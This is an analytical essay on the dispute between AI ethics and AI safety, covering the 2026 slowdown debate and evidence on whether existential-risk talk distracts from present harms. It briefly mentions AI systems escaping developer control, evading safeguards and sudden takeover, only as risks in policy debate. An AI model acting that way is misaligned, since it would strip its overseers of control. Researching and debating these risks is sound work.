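Safety researchers have usually started with the technical problem of controlling AI systems. A law requiring that a highly capable system be kept under control is of little use if nobody knows how to do it. The UK's Alignment Project funds research on this problem on the premise that current methods of training and control will probably not be enough for future systems.

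The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, took the opposing view in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023). They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. If a ministry instructs an AI system to cut off people's benefits without any chance to appeal, better control of the system would not help them.

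The technical and political work often depend on each other. AlgorithmWatch studied how language models handled regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation did not work well for regional candidates. Engineers need people who know the local politics to find such faults before they can fix them.

The two communities also disagree about how much freedom developers have. Bristow and colleagues describe a tendency in AI safety to see the future as partly fixed by competition between companies and countries, which no single developer can escape. People in AI ethics are more likely to say that developers choose what to build and should answer for it. On this view, a company that blames a race it has joined is making an excuse. Safety researchers can reply that a company that drops out may leave the field to less careful rivals.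 Either view could be right about a particular company, depending on how large its lead is and what its rivals would do.

By 2026, leading figures in AI safety were also asking for political remedies. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work within AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and wanted governments to require this of every leading developer. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. AlgorithmWatch would go further and give communities affected by AI a part in governing it. A team of experts can tell whether a company follows its own safety rules, but those rules may leave out the people who label its data or live beside its data centres.

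### Whether anyone should build it

Many discussions of safe AI assume that somebody will build AGI. Loi and colleagues call this technological determinism because it treats a guess about the future as a premise and leaves the public to discuss only how to live with AGI.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more radical case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue, among other things, that nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe, because it is meant to do almost everything and so has no specification to test against. A builder can test a bridge because somebody has specified what weight it must carry. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks.

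Gebru and Torres also trace what they call the "TESCREAL" movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve the human population through selective breeding. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some movements in this loose family hope to enhance human beings with technology or to spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' attitudes towards race, class and disability survive in the effort to build AGI, and that its backers use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

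Safety researchers have called this unfair. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics inside and outside the community argue that the acronym merges distinct ideas, and that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe. The second reply is stronger. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the ideas came from, nobody can learn from that history whether a machine will escape control, though it can help explain why a small group came to treat AGI as an obvious goal. The argument about testing doesn't depend on the history, so a safety researcher could accept it without accepting any of the claims about eugenics.

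Some critics want a different kind of technology. The journalist Karen Hao argued for tools that assist workers instead of replacing them in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. A program that helps a doctor read scans has a defined use, and Hao says such tools lead to better diagnoses. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Hao takes as an open plan to automate jobs.

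In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued for building AI and called both stopping and pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He hopes that AI will help to cure diseases and reduce poverty, fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The promise is hard to rely on because he did not say what evidence would change the company's mind or who outside it would judge.

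Others in AI safety flatly disagree with him. Prospect, a British magazine, describes the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and Gebru all oppose the race to build AGI, even though they fear a machine with almost unlimited abilities while she thinks companies exaggerate what their machines can do. On this question, Yudkowsky is closer to Gebru, one of AI safety's harshest critics, than to the head of a company that grew out of AI safety.

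### More than two camps

The usual labels, "near-term" for discrimination and "long-term" for loss of control, make the division look tidier than it is. Bristow and colleagues point out that both are poor names, because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and a loss of control might cause serious harm within a decade.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed replacing the distinction between near-term and long-term research with four separate questions: whether a researcher studies present or much more advanced systems, whether the effects arrive soon or far in the future, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The same research can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. If a government used today's facial recognition to suppress all opposition, the effects could last for generations and be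 as severe as many that safety researchers fear, so research on this danger fits neither label.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned the distinction between present harms and existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Manipulation might make people distrust the news, surveillance might weaken political opposition, and automation might disrupt the economy. A cyberattack or an epidemic that a healthy society would have survived could then cause a permanent collapse.

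If she is right, someone who protects elections or fights unlawful surveillance may also be reducing existential risk, and a safety researcher has a practical reason to support that work. But it is hard to show that the damage would be "permanent", because societies have recovered from wars, plagues and dictatorships, and nobody knows at what point accumulated damage would make recovery impossible. Her hypothesis therefore needs to be backed by an argued forecast, just as the AI takeover hypothesis does. It does not require a superintelligent machine, though, so people who think superintelligence is a fantasy can still take it seriously.

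Bristow and colleagues mention other disagreements that don't divide neatly between ethics and safety, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. For example, someone might expect rapid progress and still worry more about AI companies than about the systems they build.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

All of these disagreements came up in 2026, when people inside the AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. On 28 July, two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

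The letter was much more cautious than the pause letter of 2023 and did not yet ask anybody to slow down. Its signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could hold all of them to the same standard, since a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to less cautious rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears an AI catastrophe, endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He would have been more explicit about existential risk, but thought the letter's restraint had allowed people with different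 views of the danger to sign.

Critics questioned whether the signatories were sincere. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg, whose own chief scientist had signed, complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of doom.

The argument became much louder in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. The Week reports that one of his posts received more than 172 million views. It also quotes Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

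Amodei's first essay appeared days later. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Trying to make them safe, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The *Stochastic Parrots* response to the 2023 letter had rejected it for nearly the opposite reason, on the grounds that it credited the machines with powers they did not have. By 2026, Amodei believed that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Besides outside evaluators, he proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He was not willing to let China catch up in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*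 notes that he still supported restricting its access to advanced chips.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, and Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop.

Several critics in and around AI ethics objected less to slowing down than to who would decide how. Emily Bender told Prospect that the news coverage had treated people inside the industry as the experts while ignoring its critics. She wanted many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power. Her point is fair about AI's effects on work, politics or public knowledge, on which a machine-learning engineer has no special authority. But an engineer at Anthropic knows a good deal about whether current training methods produce systems that follow instructions. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College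 London, warned that rules built around a "future fantasy" would miss where power lies now.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to go public, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, Gebru warned in a CNN interview late in the year that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security does not help society, because citizens then lose their say over which systems companies build and who answers for them. Her criticism applies equally to Trump's and Amodei's positions, since both argue from competition with China.

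Alexander replied to a cruder suspicion, that the warnings were a plot to raise share prices, distract the public or capture regulators. His best evidence is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it is hard to believe that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product. This does not rebut Karpf, who was willing to grant that the fear was genuine, since a sincere person can still design rules that suit his own company. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) found the suspicions about motives reasonable but still supported a slowdown, on the grounds that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power.

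By the end of November, Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. His second essay outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and the pace of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz still found the plan inadequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that Anthropic could not draw the industry into a race for better safety without also speeding up the race to superintelligence.

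### Four ways of dealing with the other community

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling such disagreements. In radical confrontation, one side mainly tries to discredit the other. TRT World's opinion piece on the 2023 pause letter comes close to this. It described the background of longtermism as racist and listed Bostrom, Musk and the disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried among its famous supporters, but discrediting them does not answer the letter. Confrontation can bring neglected facts to light, and the piece also described the badly paid workers who label training data. But a reader who already sympathised with the letter would probably notice the insult first. Safety advocates did the same when they dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues".

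Disengagement means refusing to discuss the substance of the disagreement. Prospect's article on the September warnings is a partial example. It argued that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger was to challenge their framing of the debate, not their probabilities. The framing deserves criticism, but someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction will want to know why the number is wrong, and refusing to discuss it will leave them just as frightened.

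In compartmentalised coexistence, the two communities share a platform but acknowledge each other only in words. The pause letter, for example, cites both *Superintelligence* and *Stochastic Parrots* in a footnote. This let the Future of Life Institute present its warning as backed by a broad body of research without settling whether the two works described the same danger.

In critical bridging, researchers identify exactly where they disagree and work together where they can, for example by designing a test that both sides would accept. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body for people from both communities, as an existing effort. A shared organisation makes such work easier, but the two communities could still attend separate sessions and never talk to each other. Stronger evidence of critical bridging would be a safety test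 that ethics researchers had helped to write and whose results they would trust.

### Joint action and its limits

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the conflict between the two communities rests mostly on misunderstandings, including the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. If they must fight anyone, he wants them to join forces against the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Bristow and colleagues also find that both communities want strong regulation, support many of the same policies and believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Still, clearing up misunderstandings would not settle the dispute about whether rights can be traded against expected lives.

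The most successful joint action so far was against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general, and Amodei all opposed the moratorium. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

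The moratorium threatened both Colorado's law against discrimination by automated decision systems and a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, which New York's legislature had just approved. Its opponents therefore did not need to agree about AI, since someone who cared only about unfair hiring programs and someone who cared only about extinction could oppose the same clause for different reasons. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei still opposed broad pre-emption in his November 2026 essay, which suggests that the alliance has lasted to some extent.

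Uniting people behind a positive demand is harder. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The signatories came from both sides of American politics, but this doesn't show that the two research communities agreed. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is a marketing story has little reason to ask for a ban on it, and may worry that asking for one makes the story more believable.

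Amodei's outline for legislation has a similar problem. None of its five headings names discrimination, the treatment of workers or the taking of data without consent. The two communities' agendas come closest on auditing. An auditor with full access to a company could find out whether a new model evades its safeguards and where its training data came from. The Future of Life Institute and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors could both support that access, as long as the law required auditors to investigate both questions and publish what they found.

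## Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. An auditor who has to check for both loss of control and stolen training data has limited time, and a legislator deciding what to regulate first has even less. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell of *Stochastic Parrots*), said in 2024 that concentrating on the danger of extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Joy Buolamwini, of *Gender Shades*, made a narrower complaint in 2023. She objected to people playing down existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this diverts money and legislators' time.

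### The steps of the argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from press articles and interviews, and quote Mitchell. Their version begins with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. A further premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

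That further premise assumes that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms. Suppose existential risk gets five extra minutes on the evening news. Present harms lose coverage only if those minutes would otherwise have gone to wrongful arrests or unfair hiring programs, rather than to an unrelated subject such as football. The argument therefore needs two factual claims: that talk of existential risk changes what the public, researchers, funders or legislators attend to, and that present harms get less attention as a result.

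Talk of existential risk has probably changed what politicians focus on. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk from AI came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is harder to show that present harms get less attention as a result. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on one danger. Attention is finite, but AI took up very little of it before ChatGPT, and someone who becomes interested in AI because of a frightening headline may go on to read about its other dangers.

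Calling a shift of attention a "distraction" also implies that it is a mistake. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained wrist to treat another who is having a heart attack has not been distracted. Whether a shift of attention towards extinction is justified depends largely on how likely extinction is. Evidence about attention can show whether present harms received less of it, but not whether that would have been a mistake.

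Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention or resources away from addressing present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

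Their reasoning about causes is good, but some of their evidence is weak. To show that companies attend to present harms, they note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", but a company can apologise for a fault that is already public and still prefer to talk about future risks.

### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly whether warnings of extinction make individuals care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

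Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or politics would not explain the results.

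Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. This question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 Hoes and Gilardi asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. If talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, the same headlines should also lower concern about immediate harms.

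| Rating of immediate harms | Change when first measured | Change in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few low p-values will appear by chance, so the values in the table include a correction.

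Five of the six changes are increases, although only the one in Study 1 is statistically clear. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, whose published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so an effect on British readers remains possible.

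Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. This last answer is odd, since existential harms include the end of humanity, and it suggests that many participants did not take the scale very literally.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest kind of distraction, in which frightened readers stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the 2023 dispute, partly because reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following months of news. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may also displace one about wrongful arrests, and the experiments could not measure this effect because the control group read nothing. Finally, participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a committee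 with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

Hoes and Gilardi also did not study officials, editors or grant-makers, whose decisions matter more than those of an average reader. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the finding leaves open how funding, regulation and institutional agendas are affected.

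### What the news covered

News coverage is a rough guide to what editors consider important. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the articles that reported negative effects of AI and sort those effects into categories. This left 16,312 articles, each of which could fall into several categories.

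About half of them (50.6%) covered harm to society, mostly economic damage and deception. A third (32.9%) dealt with legal matters and rights, including 13.0% on discrimination and bias. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, and environmental damage in only 1.86%. Bias therefore received nearly twice as much coverage as existential risk. The complaint that present harms are neglected is better supported for environmental damage, such as data centres' water use.

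These figures make it hard to believe that existential risk dominated the news, but they have weaknesses. The totals cover almost three years, so they don't show whether coverage shifted in the spring of 2023, when the two open letters appeared. They count a front-page story and a short item on page 20 equally. Allaham and colleagues also dropped several categories that the model sorted badly, including the concentration of power, one of the main concerns of AI ethics.

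Studies with other samples had similar findings. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared six countries and found that social, economic and environmental harms again came first. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analysed three leading American newspapers and found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

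Attention to extinction risk has also risen and fallen. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) looked back on 2023 and observed that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Six months later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the subject was back in the mainstream.

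American federal protections against AI's present harms weakened during the lull in talk of existential risk, when they should have grown stronger if that talk had been holding them back. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025 because he wanted fewer restrictions on AI companies. One change of president is weak evidence, but in this case hostility to regulation did far more damage to rules on present harms than fear of extinction had done.

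### Searches and grants

The first attempts to measure distraction over time used data from 2023, some of which Swoboda and colleagues cite. Google searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation higher after that spring's warnings than between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. (A standard deviation measures how much the number of searches usually varies.) Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half as much.

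A simple statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI gave mixed results. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by about 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear effect. People search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, so that fall is hard to interpret.

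Some critics of the extinction warnings gained an audience because of them. The Twitter followings of Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, jumped around the time the warnings peaked, perhaps because journalists needed someone to argue the other side.

The search data show that interest in present harms did not fall in absolute terms. They cannot show how much there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI, so interest in present harms could have risen even if talk of extinction was holding it back.

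Grants are firmer evidence, at least for the early period. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. Grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these awards might partly reflect decisions made before the extinction warnings.

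In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI, mainly on present harms. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years. Pledged money may not all be spent, and these sums don't show which field is better funded. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction had ended support for other work.

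The two communities also draw on different donors. Ford and MacArthur have long funded civil rights and social causes, whereas Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, grew out of effective altruism. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI, it would be more likely to spend the money on pandemics or malaria than on DAIR. Direct competition is more likely where one budget covers both fields, as in a university department, a government research programme or a company with a single "responsible AI" team. Nobody seems to have measured distraction in such places, and doing so would be a better test than comparing foundations that would not have funded the same people anyway.

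### What the laws cover

We can compare what laws covered before and after the warnings of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues use two American examples to argue that politicians had not become preoccupied with the future. They cite Biden's executive order and the decision of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Trump has since revoked the order, and Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk a year after his veto, so later laws provide better evidence.

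#### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction warnings of spring 2023. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed duties on "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, lending, education and policing. If talk of existential risk displaced concern about present harms, these provisions should have shrunk after the warnings.

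Instead, legislators added to the draft Act. A group of members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter with their own, in which they distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control. It also kept the bans and the duties for high-risk systems, so job applicants, for example, did not lose any protection when the new requirements were added.

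Efforts to address present harms suffered a setback in November 2025, when the European Commission moved to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its stated reasons, that technical standards were late and that companies needed simpler rules, were unrelated to extinction risk.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much narrower than the EU Act. It requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. These include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A hiring program that turned away 100,000 qualified women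 would not count. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach.

Neither law is strictly about existential risk, because an accident that kills 51 people does not threaten humanity's survival. But both leave out almost everything that AI ethics researchers study. They would support the distraction argument if legislators had passed them instead of laws on those subjects.

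California passed laws on present harms separately. Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. State regulations against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect the same month. In New York City, employers who use such systems have needed an independent bias audit since 2023, and the RAISE Act left that requirement in place.

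One important bill on present harms did fail in California that autumn. SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. The veto was a real loss for workers' rights, but nothing in his veto message suggests that fear of extinction influenced the decision.

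Final votes are an incomplete record because they don't show bills that nobody had time to draft, and legislative staff who spent months on catastrophic risk might otherwise have worked on something else. But nobody has produced an example of a present-harm law that failed because legislators were busy with extinction risk. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also no longer believed the version of the argument about political coalitions, because the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order.

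### Who sets the agenda

Most of this evidence does not rebut a more serious complaint, that concern about existential risk could determine whom governments consult and what new institutions study even if total attention to present harms rises. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that influence over which risks get attention and whose expertise counts can shape regulation "without companies writing every rule". According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), presenting AI as an unprecedented threat that only specialists understand favours "the authority of industry insiders over democratic deliberation".

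*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s. The cigarette makers responded to bad news by calling for more research, whereas the AI industry, Kayser-Bril writes, "floods the zone with potential future risks". Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the tobacco industry. They argue that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down their products' dangers, so executives evidently do not need to talk about extinction to influence policy.

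Older news coverage supports Swoboda and colleagues on this point. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study of British news about AI from 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, so industry insiders were already the usual experts five years before the extinction statement.

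Fear of extinction may still have made interviewers more deferential. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." A presenter told that a hiring program was biased would probably have asked for the evidence.

Talk of extinction does not always benefit the industry. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned in 2023 that speculation about the future could crowd out more immediate problems. A vice president at Google co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. A company that expects strict rules on its most powerful models has an interest in calling the danger behind those rules a distraction.

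#### The summit and the UK institute

Existential risk did shape the agenda of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophe or loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already addressing those harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to a climate summit, which naturally concentrates on global warming rather than habitat loss. That defence is reasonable for a two-day meeting but weaker for a permanent institution.

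The government announced such an institution, the AI Safety Institute, at the summit. Its original remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

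People worried about bias lost something valuable, because the British regulators that enforce discrimination law lack the institute's technical staff and its access to unreleased models. These regulators cannot check whether a new model treats Black applicants unfairly until somebody uses it.

But the change only partly supports the claim that concern about future risks displaces work on present harms. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, which are present harms. The timing suggests a political explanation as well. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation of AI, and the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had good reason to drop the word "safety" and the subject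 of bias. Still, the institute kept its research on loss of control when it dropped research on bias, so ministers evidently found loss of control easier to present as a security issue.

#### A list of risks in Brussels

The clearest case of displacement may be the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025 to explain how developers of the most capable models should meet their duties on systemic risk. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Whether developers assess other risks, including those to fundamental rights, depends more on their own judgement.

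A reasonable argument for the shorter list is that discrimination usually happens when an employer or a bank uses a system, and the Act deals with those uses elsewhere. But if one model underlies a thousand hiring programs, it makes sense to look for bias once, in the model, instead of hoping that a thousand employers will find it. The drafters were able to include several risks, and they decided which ones companies could treat as optional. Surveys of public concern and figures on foundation grants would not capture a decision like that.

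The summit, the institute and the code make the complaint about agendas much more plausible than the claim that total attention has fallen. They do not show that existential risk was the main cause, because companies also wanted shorter lists and politicians wanted fewer arguments about bias. Finding out would require comparing the drafts with the submissions officials received, to see whether discrimination was dropped at the request of people worried about extinction or people who wanted less paperwork.

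### The complaint in reverse

Some people in AI safety think that attention to present harms distracts from existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky began calling his cause "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought the word "safety" had come to mean smaller problems. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post that defends work on extinction risk, argues that laws already cover current harms but few address extinction-level threats. Others complain that quarrels over biased chatbots have made Republicans in Washington suspicious of anything called safety, including work on catastrophic risk that they might otherwise support.

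This complaint needs the same kind of evidence as the original. The figures on news coverage will not settle it, because whether people think 7% of articles on AI's harms is too few or too many to mention extinction depends on how likely they think extinction is. Hoes and Gilardi's hypothesis addressed only whether concern about extinction displaces concern about bias, not the reverse.

The point about existing laws is partly right. American law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964, whether by a person or a program. But an applicant who never learns that a program rejected her will find it hard to sue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also weaken the claim that no laws specifically address catastrophic risks.

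Some remedies for existential risk would conflict with efforts to reduce present harms, even if attention were unlimited. A government that allowed only three companies to train the most powerful models could inspect those companies more easily and might slow the race between them. It would also give them a protected market and more power over everyone who depends on their products, which is one of the present harms that AI ethics researchers most want to prevent.

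## What counts as ethics-washing

A company that wants lighter rules, or rules that shut out its rivals, can argue for them on safety or ethical grounds. Ethics-washing means using ethical language or institutions to reduce scrutiny or regulation without a matching change in conduct. Many critics use the word more loosely, for almost any ethical statement by a company they distrust. A stricter test would look at what the company claimed, what it then did, and whether the claim kept regulators or critics away.

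### How the term spread

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were offering "ethics" as an easier alternative. He described a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who kept stressing at a conference how ethically the company behaved, and who blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

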